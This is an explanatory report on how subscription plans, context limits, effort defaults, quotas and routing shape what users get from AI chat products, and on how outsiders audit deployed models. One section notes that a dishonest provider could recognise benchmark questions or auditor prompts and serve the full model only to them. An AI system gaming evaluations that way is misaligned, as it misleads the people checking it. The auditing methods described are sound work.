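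| OpenAI API | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 100% | 9 September |
| Claude chat, paid plans | Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 25 November |
| | Fable 5 | 500,000 | 50% | 25 November |
| Claude API | Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 100% | November |
| Gemini app | No paid plan | 32,000 | 3% | November |
| | Plus | 128,000 | 12% | November |
| | Pro and Ultra | 1,000,000 | about 100% | November |
| Gemini API | Gemini 4 models | 1,048,576 | 100% | November |

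The Business figures come from a copy of OpenAI's pricing page, and AI Toolbox took the other ChatGPT figures from OpenAI's pages in September. The Claude chat figures come from Anthropic. Google listed the same app limits in April as AI Toolbox (2026) did in November, and Google's developer documentation gives the same input limit for the earlier Gemini 3 models.

These context limits are mostly product decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna accepts 1,050,000 tokens through the API, according to AI Toolbox, but Free users of ChatGPT get the same model with a 27,000-token window. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.6 a window of 500,000 tokens in chat, a million in Claude Code and 200,000 in Cowork, its product for office tasks.

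The difference in how much text a person can enter is even larger, with a developer able to send nearly 200 times as much as a Free user. OpenAI estimates that the 27,000-token window leaves room for only about 12 pages from the user. Its estimates for reasoning models work out to 400 tokens a page, so 12 pages are only about 4,800 tokens, less than a fifth of the window. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 input tokens through the API, according to OpenAI, or roughly 2,300 pages at the same rate.

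Customers may have trouble finding out how large their context window is. In June, OpenAI's pricing page listed a 27,000-token window for Free users of GPT-5.5 Instant, while its help page for the same model listed 16,000. By December, the company's help page on GPT-6 in ChatGPT listed no window sizes.

A company's strongest reasoning mode doesn't always have its longest context window. In April, Google limited Deep Think to 192,000 tokens, even for Ultra subscribers, who had a million with other models. Google gave no reason, but Deep Think already uses a lot of computation because it does much more reasoning.

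Some users doubt that they receive the advertised window. Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* describes a complaint that Gemini could read a huge file at first but forgot earlier messages after about 16,000 tokens of conversation. Others said that AI Studio, Google's site for developers, gave them the full window. These are anecdotes, and Google had not yet replied. A model can also overlook text still in its window, so forgetting alone doesn't prove that the app removed anything.

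### How much of a long text a model can use

Anthropic's *Context windows* warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls "context rot". How far they fall depends heavily on the task.

Finding a stated fact in a long input is now relatively easy for models. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and compared this kind of recall with two harder abilities: tracking something that changes, such as the contents of a program after many edits, and learning a pattern from examples, such as a chess player's style from past games. Each ability had six sets of tasks.

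The best commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had near-perfect recall at 512,000 tokens, but on three of the tracking tasks they were often no better than simple baselines such as guessing. In one of these tasks, the model reads a long list of swaps between cups and must say where the balls end up. A person with enough time could do this perfectly, but missing a single swap can make the answer wrong.

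Some models scored as much as 80% lower at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000. Pattern learning sometimes improved at moderate lengths, as one would expect with more examples to learn from, but then it also declined.

The test conditions probably understated how well the commercial models would perform for a well-equipped customer. Yen and colleagues ran the models at medium effort, limited their space for reasoning and told them not to rely on code. A model with a code tool could write a short program that tracks the cups exactly. More reasoning alone may not be enough, though. In a separate test of models that reason before answering, raising the reasoning allowance from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but results levelled off after that.

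Accuracy can fall well before 100,000 tokens. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model built to choose among fixed options, on LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. Jev was right 93.5% of the time on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% at around 20,000. The longer inputs came with different questions, so some of the drop may be due to harder questions. A second test partly avoided this problem by varying where the relevant sentence appeared. Jev and two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, all did worst when it was near the middle of the input.

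Longer documents can also lead models to make things up. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents, and every one did worse at the longer length. The rate at which GLM 4.5 Air invented answers about things absent from the documents rose from 3.4% to 12.4%, and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 44% to 52%. Scout was already unreliable at 128,000 tokens, so most customers probably lost little when some hosting companies capped it there.

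Models can also fail on long inputs because the task is hard. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in other ways. It tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several did well on the basic versions, but performance collapsed on the harder ones. A model therefore has no single usable context length. A length that works for finding a clause in a contract may be far too long for working out how 50 amendments interact.

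### What a shorter window loses

The shorter window is a disadvantage only when the relevant text doesn't fit in it. If all of it fits, the user may get a better answer than someone who fills a longer window with irrelevant files.

Suppose the answer to a question is on one page of a 100-page document. A model finds it 95% of the time in a short extract and 75% of the time in the whole document. If the product reads only the last 20 pages, and the answer is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of success is

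0.20 × 95% = 19%

The longer window performs much better overall despite its lower accuracy. The shorter one would do better only if the extract included the right page more than 79% of the time. A good search tool might achieve that rate, but cutting off the oldest text won't.

Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens*, an announcement in German, quotes a customer who wants a lawyer to see five versions of a 100-page agreement in one session. OpenAI estimates that the reasoning window holds about 680 pages on ChatGPT Pro and about 320 on Plus, so those 500 pages would fit on Pro but not on Plus. A Free user could enter only part of one version. The lawyer must also compare the versions, which is harder than recall, so the answer might be unreliable even if all five fit.

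Beyond a few hundred thousand tokens, the loss is probably much smaller for most work. Someone who needs to find a fact in half a million tokens would notice the difference between a 256,000-token plan and the API, but both might give a poor answer if the model has to follow thousands of changes and can't use code.

These tests vary the length of the input but not the plan, so they don't measure how many points ChatGPT or Gemini subscribers lose because of their plan's limits. Measuring that would require asking the same model the same questions in both the chat app and the API, using documents too long for the app. For most users the obstacle is price, since the longer window is available through the API to anyone who can pay for it and set it up.

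### Summaries, search and notes

Software can make up for some of the lost length. When a conversation nears the limit, the Claude app condenses the earlier messages, provided the user is on a paid plan and has code execution switched on. Anthropic says this lets most conversations continue indefinitely, though it uses more of the user's allowance. In Cowork, Claude Sonnet 5 condenses the conversation at 500,000 tokens, half its million-token window. Anthropic doesn't explain why condensing starts this early, but it could save money, protect accuracy or both.

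According to AI Toolbox, ChatGPT usually drops the oldest messages without notice when its context window is full, and sometimes ends the conversation with a message that it has reached its maximum length. AI Toolbox sells an extension that deals with this, so it has an interest in emphasising the problem.

A summary leaves out details before anyone knows which ones will matter. If each summary keeps 95% of the details a job will need, only about 60% of the earliest details will remain after ten summaries. In the German announcement, another customer welcomed the million-token window because engineers investigating a system failure could keep every theory in view without repeated condensing. Anthropic chose the quotation to promote the product, but condensing could plausibly cause this difficulty, since an early clue may look unimportant until the engineers know the cause.

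Claude's Projects feature stores a user's files and loads only the passages that seem relevant, so a collection can be larger than the context window. This kind of search works better for isolated facts, though it may miss a passage that uses unexpected words. It is poorly suited to questions that depend on every page.

Notes are most useful for keeping track of changes. In the cup task, a model needs only the current position of each ball, however many swaps came before. It could read a few hundred swaps, write down the positions and start the next batch from there. An agent editing a program can do something similar by saving its files and keeping a list of unfinished work. Each step then fits in a modest context window, but any mistake in the notes will carry over into every later step.

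## Published terms: plans, defaults and quotas

Subscription plans limit how long a conversation can be, which models a customer can select, how much those models can reason and how much work they will do in a week. Help pages and price lists are good evidence of what each group of users is allowed to do, but not of how well a product performs, because a permitted setting may not improve the answer. Max effort, for example, added nothing to Fable 5.1's score on the Intelligence Index.

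### What each plan includes

The table lists the consumer plans of late 2026. The highest setting is the most reasoning a user can select in the chat app. A dash means there is no figure.

| Plan | Monthly price | Models in the chat app | Highest setting | Default | Allowance |
| --- | ---: | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | Unlimited everyday text chats |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | Unlimited everyday text chats |
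| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | Extra High | – | In Work and Codex, 5–45 Astra messages per five hours, plus a weekly limit |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Pro | – | No five-hour limit in Work and Codex; a weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro in chat |
| Claude Free | $0 | Sonnet, Haiku | Max | High or medium, by model | "Limited" |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Also Opus; Fable for an extra charge | Max | High or medium, by model | 1× |
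| Claude Max | $100 | Also Fable, for up to half the weekly limit | Max | High or medium, by model | 5× Claude Pro |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | Same as Max | Max | High or medium, by model | 10× Claude Pro per week |
| Gemini Free | $0 | Chosen automatically | Extended | Standard | 1× |
| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Extended | Standard | 2× Gemini Free |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Also Gemini 4 Neon | Extended | Standard | 4× Gemini Free |
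| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Also Gemini 4 Carbon | Deep Think | Standard | 20× or 80× Gemini Free |

The ChatGPT Pro terms come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and the chat allowances from its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* and *What is ChatGPT Go*. The Go and Plus prices are US prices from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, which dates from the time of GPT-5.2. The Claude models and multiples come from Anthropic, and the price of Ultra from IntuitionLabs' *Claude Pricing* (2025), updated in December 2026. The Gemini models and prices come from Google's *Get more out of Gemini*. The Gemini reasoning settings date from mid-2026, before Gemini 4, and the Claude defaults are those for developers, so the apps may now differ.

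Neither Anthropic nor Google states its basic allowance in tokens, so a reader can compare two plans from the same company but can't tell whether Claude Pro allows more work than Google AI Pro. Anthropic's weekly allowance rises in proportion to price, so the plans that cost five and ten times as much as Pro allow five and ten times the usage. Google's top plan, at $199.99, costs ten times as much as AI Pro but allows twenty times the usage.

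A $20 subscription may include a stronger model than those available in its chat app. With Google AI Pro, the strongest model in the Gemini app is Neon, but subscribers in some countries can use Carbon in AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search. ChatGPT Plus includes Astra only in Work and Codex.

These terms change quickly. On 24 November, Google listed Gemini 4 Argon for AI Pro subscribers, but by early December it listed Neon instead. Further down the December page, Google still called the much older 3.1 Pro its leading model. In September, OpenAI told some subscribers on its $200 plan that it would reduce their allowance. It then cancelled the cut and doubled the allowance of those who already had less.

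### How quotas discourage high effort

A long job at high effort uses much more of a quota than a short question, so the number of messages a quota covers varies widely. For Plus subscribers, OpenAI estimates that a five-hour quota covers 5 to 45 messages to Astra, 15 to 150 to GPT-6 Sol or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the three. A job counts against the quota even if the model makes a mistake or doesn't finish.

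Under a quota of this kind, each increase in effort leaves the user with less allowance for later work. If the allowance runs down in proportion to the costs that Artificial Analysis measured for Astra, a subscriber who could finish 40 tasks at low effort could finish only nine at max effort.

Google used to limit the number of prompts. In April 2026, AI Pro subscribers got 100 prompts a day with its Pro model and 300 with the faster Thinking model. A hard question counted the same as an easy one, so subscribers had no reason to save computation within a prompt. In May, Google switched to limits based on computation, which refresh every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap. Extended thinking and Deep Think now use up the allowance faster.

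Users soon complained that they were hitting the new limits too quickly. 9to5Google's *Google adjusts Gemini’s new usage limits in response to complaints* (2026) reports that Google responded by capping how much of the quota a single Gemini 3.1 Pro prompt could use. The cap keeps one question from using most of a subscriber's weekly allowance, but several demanding questions can still use it up.

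Lowering the effort on a strong model can be a better way to save than switching to a weaker one. In an example from Anthropic, a smaller model at high effort misses a price change while analysing why customers left, and the user has to ask again. The stronger model at medium effort finds it the first time.

Customers can often pay to get past a quota. OpenAI sells eligible Plus and Pro subscribers an instant reset of their Work and Codex allowance. Credits also extend that allowance, but OpenAI does not list ordinary chat among the products that accept them. A Pro subscriber who runs out of GPT-6 Pro messages in chat may therefore have to wait or continue in Codex.

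### The settings people get if they change nothing

For developers, Anthropic sets the default effort to high on Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 and to medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Earlier Opus models defaulted to high, so a developer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying a level drops to medium, though the newer model may still perform better.

On the Intelligence Index, leaving the default in place cost Fable 5.1 users three points and Astra users five.

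In the Claude apps, the effort menu marks a default level for each model and lets users choose any level up to max. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* doesn't restrict this choice to paying customers, and it recommends the defaults for everyday tasks. On Enterprise plans, an administrator can set the starting level for new chats and make some levels unavailable to employees.

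Gemini's default is Standard thinking. In July, 9to5Google reported that Google was removing the word "Standard" from the menu, leaving only an option to turn on Extended thinking. According to Android Authority, free users could also select Extended thinking, but only Ultra subscribers could use Deep Think. Free users could therefore get more reasoning without subscribing, but they had to turn on Extended thinking in the menu, and it used up their allowance faster.

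### Automatic routing between quick and slow modes

A router is software that chooses which model answers a request, or how much the model reasons. It can save a lot of computation by sending only difficult requests to the slow mode.

Suppose a quick mode answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a slow mode answers the same 70 plus 15 more. A router that sends 20 questions to the slow mode at random will gain about three correct answers, for a total of 73. A router that sends 20 questions but can detect difficult ones might gain ten, for a total of 80. Both use the same amount of slow reasoning, so the difference in the user's score comes from how well the router detects difficult questions.

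OpenAI introduced a router of this kind in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. That November, Google Search's AI Mode also began routing the hardest questions to Gemini 3 Pro, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025) reports. Free users of the Gemini app now get automatic model selection too.

Routing can also depend on how busy the servers are. Beebom saw the Gemini app answer with the Thinking model instead of Pro because demand for Pro was much higher. A user may therefore get a weaker answer to the same question, on the same plan, when demand is high. Google's April terms also let people continue a chat with its Fast model once they had used up their Pro or Thinking quota.

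### How Fable 5 left the cheaper plans

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a limit set by supply. When Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, the Pro, Max, Team and per-seat Enterprise plans included it at no extra cost. Anthropic expected demand to be very high and hard to predict, so it planned to charge for the model through usage credits from 23 June until it had enough capacity.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ended on 1 July, interrupted this schedule. A promotion then let subscribers use up to half their weekly limit on Fable 5 until 19 July, according to Anthropic. From 20 July, subscribers on Max and premium Team seats kept the model permanently, while those on Pro and standard Team seats had to pay extra for it.

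The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that even subscribers who kept Fable 5 had their regular limits cut by 33%, because a temporary bonus ended on the same day. If a Max subscriber's weekly limit had been 100 units, with 50 available for Fable, the new limit was about 67, with 33 for Fable. Pro subscribers received a one-time credit of $100. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, that would pay for two million output tokens, or fewer once input was counted. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had been hard to manage and frustrating for users, and said it was investing in more capacity.

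The later models followed the same pattern. Fable 5.1 cost Pro subscribers extra from the start, and Notebookcheck noted that Anthropic offered no second credit. In November, the Pro plan included Fable 5.2 for launch week only, until 16 November, according to claudefa.st. After that, subscribers had to pay by the token again. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 costs an average of $6.72 to complete a FrontierCode task at high effort, so three tasks cost about as much as a month of Claude Pro.

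Safety can't explain why Fable left the Pro plan, because Pro subscribers who bought credits could still use the same weights with the same classifiers. Capacity may be only part of the reason, since selling Fable by the token also brings in more money from heavy users. Anthropic continued to sell it that way on the Pro plan through two later releases.

Anthropic and Google reserve the right to tighten limits when computing capacity is short. *What is the Max plan?* allows Anthropic to add further caps at its discretion, even for customers who pay $100 a month. Max and Ultra subscribers get priority when traffic is high. In its April terms, Google warned that people without a Pro or Ultra plan might face new limits first. Shortages therefore tend to widen the gap most for users on free or cheaper plans.

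### Spending inside OpenAI

The companies' own employees work with much larger budgets. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. ChatGPT's $200 plan costs about $6.67 a day over a 30-day month, so that researcher's daily use was worth 360 times what a subscriber pays.

That ratio compares one person's usage with another person's bill. Plans generally allow more use than their price would buy at list rates, so the difference in usage is smaller. Anthropic gives Max and Ultra subscribers monthly API credits of $100 and $200, equal to the full price of those plans, on top of their ordinary allowance. The low estimate for ChatGPT Plus is five Astra messages per five-hour period. If each message cost as much as Artificial Analysis's average task at low effort, the five would come to $7.10 at list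 prices, more than a third of the monthly fee.

OpenAI doesn't state what the full allowance on its $200 plan would cost at list prices. The table shows how the ratio changes under different assumptions.

| List value of the plan's monthly allowance | Value per day | Researcher's use as a multiple |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| $200 | $6.67 | 360 |
| $400 | $13 | 180 |
| $1,000 | $33 | 72 |
| $2,000 | $67 | 36 |
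| $4,000 | $133 | 18 |

The ratio also falls if the researcher works only on weekdays. Twenty-one days at $2,400 is about $50,000 a month, or 252 times the price of the plan instead of 360. But many subscribers don't use their whole allowance, so the gap in actual use is probably larger than the gap in allowances.

A researcher who spends 36 times as much as a subscriber doesn't necessarily get better answers, because spending mostly measures the amount of work done. Someone who runs dozens of agents on separate experiments could spend $2,400 in a day with every agent at an ordinary setting. Some of the money may also have been spent on models that OpenAI hasn't released.

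An outside company could also spend $2,400 a day per researcher through the API, if its rate limits allowed. Over 250 working days a year, that comes to $600,000 per researcher, more than most employers would consider. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, but it gives up whatever it could have earned by selling the same capacity.

### How many people choose to wait

Many users don't use the extra reasoning their plan includes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X in August 2025, a few days after GPT-5 launched, that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

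Before GPT-5, subscribers had to select a reasoning model from a menu of confusing names, and about 93% of Plus subscribers did not do so on a typical day. GPT-5's router could start reasoning automatically, which probably accounts for much of the increase in use after the launch. If so, the figures are better evidence of how strongly defaults affect use than of how many people wanted slower answers. Even after the launch, about three-quarters of Plus subscribers did not use reasoning on a typical day, although their plan included it.

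OpenAI partly reversed the change that December. *Wired* reported that the company had stopped routing Free and Go users to reasoning models automatically and made the quick GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Those users could still select the slower reasoning mode themselves.

People don't always lose something by not using the slow mode. Someone who asks for a recipe or a short translation may get an equally good answer in a few seconds. The figures also cover only a single day, so they would usually leave out someone who used a reasoning model once a week for a difficult problem.

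The 2025 figures are a poor guide to current use, partly because newer models reason by default. In the Claude apps, users can't turn thinking off for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. A useful figure for 2026 would be the share of work done at each effort level, broken down by plan. It would show, for instance, how many Claude users ever move from high to max and how many free Gemini users have turned on Extended thinking.

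## Outside tests of deployed products

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights or see how much computation the company allows, so they have to test a product to find out whether it delivers what its published terms describe. They can repeat a benchmark, compare the product's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model, or send the same small set of requests every day, which engineers call canary tasks.

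### Repeating a benchmark

If a tester runs a benchmark twice in the product customers use, the scores reflect everything that affects a customer's results, including default effort and classifiers. To check an effort setting, a tester can run the same tasks in the product and through the API at the named effort level, then compare scores, times and token counts.

Detecting a small drop in a product's success rate takes many runs. If each run is an independent pass or fail, a tester needs about 2,900 runs on each date to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 77% one. With that many runs, the tester still has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real drop.

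BridgeBench, which tests AI models, compared two runs of Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, and reported a surge in made-up answers. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* describes two objections: the runs used different sets of tasks, and BridgeBench hadn't repeated them to measure ordinary variation. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and one extra made-up answer accounted for much of the reported decline.

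Benchmarks can also miss a real substitution. A provider can save money by quantizing a model, or storing its weights with less precision. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several open models with quantized copies. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. Customers would lose little from that change, but quantizing the smaller Llama 3 8B lowered its score on a maths test from 20.4% to 15.2%. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the full model.

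### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Statistical tests look for differences in what a model writes, even when its score stays the same. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) sent the same prompts several times to an API and to a reference copy of the model. Their test counts how many characters or tokens match, position by position, between pairs of answers. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, the API may be serving something other than the reference model. The tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance produces an equally large difference.

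The table shows the share of substitutions that this test caught. The first three rows are based on about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, and the last row comes from Cai and colleagues.

| What the API served instead | Detected |
| --- | ---: |
| A different model, unless both were Llama models | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B in place of Llama 3.1 70B, or the reverse | 75% |
| A quantized or watermarked copy (median) | 77% |
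| A quantized copy for 20% of requests | about 5% |

When a provider substituted a quantized copy for only a fifth of requests, Cai and colleagues' test detected it 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. With smaller models, the test usually missed the quantized copy even when it answered every request. They also trained classifiers to tell the original's writing from the quantized copy's, but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

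Gao and colleagues used their test on 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Chance alone should have produced fewer than one. Some services differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would. All the services from Together AI passed. One of the researchers had co-founded that company, but the team did not share its results with any provider before publication.

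A failed test doesn't prove that customers got worse answers. On a programming test, differences in the text were only moderately related to differences in accuracy. A change in software or hardware can also alter what a model writes. When Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to several services, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

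A provider might notice an auditor who sends the same prompt repeatedly. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes sending each prompt to the API only once and using natural questions that look like normal traffic. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor typically generates 100 answers on a local copy of the model and checks where the API's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

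Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a trusted copy of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable, so auditors can't use these methods to verify the companies' own services, but they can still compare an unofficial reseller with the official API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for three resellers that offered access to models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, often to people in countries where the official service is unavailable. Of 24 model connections, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares answers to chosen questions with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially.

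Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.8% of the questions on MedQA, a medical exam, through Google's API, but only about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprints can't prove which model answered, and Zhang and colleagues don't extend their results to the other 14 resellers they identified. But researchers had used the 17 resellers in 187 papers, so some published scores may come from a different model than the one named.

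Some chips could provide stronger proof because they can run a model in a protected area and certify which software and weights they have loaded. In a test by Cai and colleagues, running a model this way reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. But the provider has to offer this feature, and customers need a way to verify the certificate.

### Checking every day

A daily canary test can reveal when a product changed. Suppose a tester runs 50 independent tasks a day and the model normally passes 80%. The daily score then has a standard error of nearly six points, so a single day at 70% is weak evidence of a change. Averaging over 30 days reduces the error to about one point, enough to detect most lasting drops of four points or more between one month and the next. A tester who reacts to every daily result outside the 95% range will get about 18 false alarms a year.

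Cheaper tests look for any change in the model instead of a change in its score. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. It could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The test only works if the provider reveals these probabilities, which Anthropic did not do in March 2025.

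Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected model changes using only the text of the responses. They looked for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, because a tiny change in the weights can change which one it produces. They sent random inputs three times each, with randomness set to its minimum, and kept those that produced different answers. This step took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial APIs, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests.

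These methods don't show whether a change made the model better or worse. They could flag a harmless software update, so the tester still has to run a benchmark. Checking the API can also miss a change in another product, as the problems with Claude Code showed in 2026.

### Anthropic's two quality reviews

Anthropic has published two detailed reviews after users complained that Claude had become worse. In both, the causes it found were outside the model's weights. The dates and models below come from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A dash means there is no figure.

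| Cause | Models | Dates | Published size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Worst on 31 August 2025 | 16% of requests in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured servers corrupted answers | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25–28 August 2025 | – |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August–2 September 2025 | – |
| A compiler fault affected the choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks in 2025 | – |
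| Claude Code's default effort fell from high to medium | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 4 March–7 April 2026 | "Slightly lower" results |
| Claude Code discarded earlier reasoning | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 26 March–10 April 2026 | – |
| Claude Code told the model to write less | Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | 16–20 April 2026 | 3% drop on one test |

The 16% figure counts affected requests, so it doesn't show how much worse the answers were. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted it took too long to notice the 2025 faults. The company marked the incident as resolved on 17 September.

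In 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic explained the change within the program and left high effort available, but most users stayed on medium. It later called the change the wrong trade-off and restored the high default after 34 days. Its review doesn't include a score for the lost performance. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 scored four points lower at medium effort than at high, and Astra scored three points lower, so Opus 4.6 plausibly lost a few points too.

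The second change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn, so Claude no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier decisions. The bug probably also made customers use up their quotas faster. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it.

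The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only after it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. None of the three changes affected the API, so daily API tests would have shown nothing unusual while Claude Code customers were getting worse results.

Willison (2026) concluded that two months of user complaints about a decline had been "grounded in real problems", although neither the models themselves nor new weights had caused the decline.

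### Fable 5's return in July 2026

When Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July after its suspension, users again complained that the model was weaker. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that BridgeBench reran its tests within a day and attributed the decline to a classifier that was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Testers can check the record a fallback leaves, but they can't confirm from outside that the weights were unchanged.

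Mercor, which runs the APEX tests of professional work, measured the drop in a separate rerun. The table uses figures from Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. The overall June score is the average of the scores on the two software parts.

| Test | June | July | Change in points |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| Software: diagnosing faults | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
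| Software overall | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the software test, so Fable lost about half its lead. A general weakening of the model would probably have lowered the other scores too. The loss was concentrated in fault diagnosis, which often resembles a search for security flaws, so the classifier explanation fits much better.

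Anthropic had disclosed the likely cause before either rerun. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". It did not estimate the loss, so the outside tests still added important information.

Even before the suspension, testers had struggled to tell which of the two models had answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Code recorded a fallback in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Vals AI therefore published two scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scores differed by only 0.2 points.

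### Complaints that tests did not confirm

Complaints that a company has secretly weakened a model can arise from chance alone. If a model fails one task in five, the probability of five failures in a row is 0.032%. If a million users each tried five tasks on the same day, about 320 would see all five fail, even if nothing had changed. Their posts could easily look like evidence of a sudden decline.

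The evidence for the BridgeBench claim was too weak to show that Opus 4.6 had changed, but Claude Code users had good reason to complain in spring 2026. Anthropic's own staff and tests did not reproduce the problems at first. A failed attempt to confirm a complaint may therefore mean only that the tester used the wrong product or too few tasks.

Some users also suspected that Opus 4.6 reasoned less at busy times. In its 2025 review, Anthropic said it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Testers could check this by running the same tasks at busy and quiet hours for several weeks. The results may differ between companies, since the Gemini app has switched models when demand was high.

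The two reviews don't show that most complaints are right, because a company has more reason to publish a review when it finds a fault than when it finds nothing. A sudden wave of similar complaints is reasonable evidence that something in the product has changed, but much weaker evidence that the company has altered the model's weights or hidden the change on purpose.

Anthropic planned one hidden reduction in capability, a safeguard that weakened Fable 5's answers about frontier AI development. Outsiders learned of it from a paragraph in the 319-page system card, not from a test. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised the day after launch. A general benchmark would almost certainly have missed the safeguard because it targeted a small share of requests.

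Detailed reports from users can reveal problems that general tests miss. Anthropic said it identified and fixed the Claude Code faults with help from people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. A useful report would include the request, the date, the product version, the effort setting and any notice that another model had answered.

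## Putting the measurements on one scale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5. It reported that the new model scored 28 points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science, about one point higher on SWE-bench Pro and two points lower on GDP.pdf with tools. The same upgrade produced all three changes, so a percentage point doesn't represent the same amount of ability on every test. A five-point loss from a classifier on one test may matter less than a two-point loss from a low effort setting on another.

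### Paying or waiting

Another unit that makes gaps easier to compare is the cost multiple, which is how many times as much a customer would have to pay per task to close the gap. On the Intelligence Index, a customer who uses GPT-6 Astra at low effort can gain the missing 14 points by paying 4.4 times as much. For Fable 5.1, going from low effort to its best setting costs 2.4 times as much. Gaps caused by permission have no cost multiple.

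The other unit is time. If the best models gain ten points a year on a test, a five-point gap on that test equals six months of progress.

A customer can often choose between paying more for a better result now and waiting for a cheaper model. Someone who used Astra at low effort to save money had to wait less than three months for GPT-6.2 Sol. That model matched Astra's best score for roughly $0.94 per task, less than Astra cost at low effort.

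### The Epoch Capabilities Index

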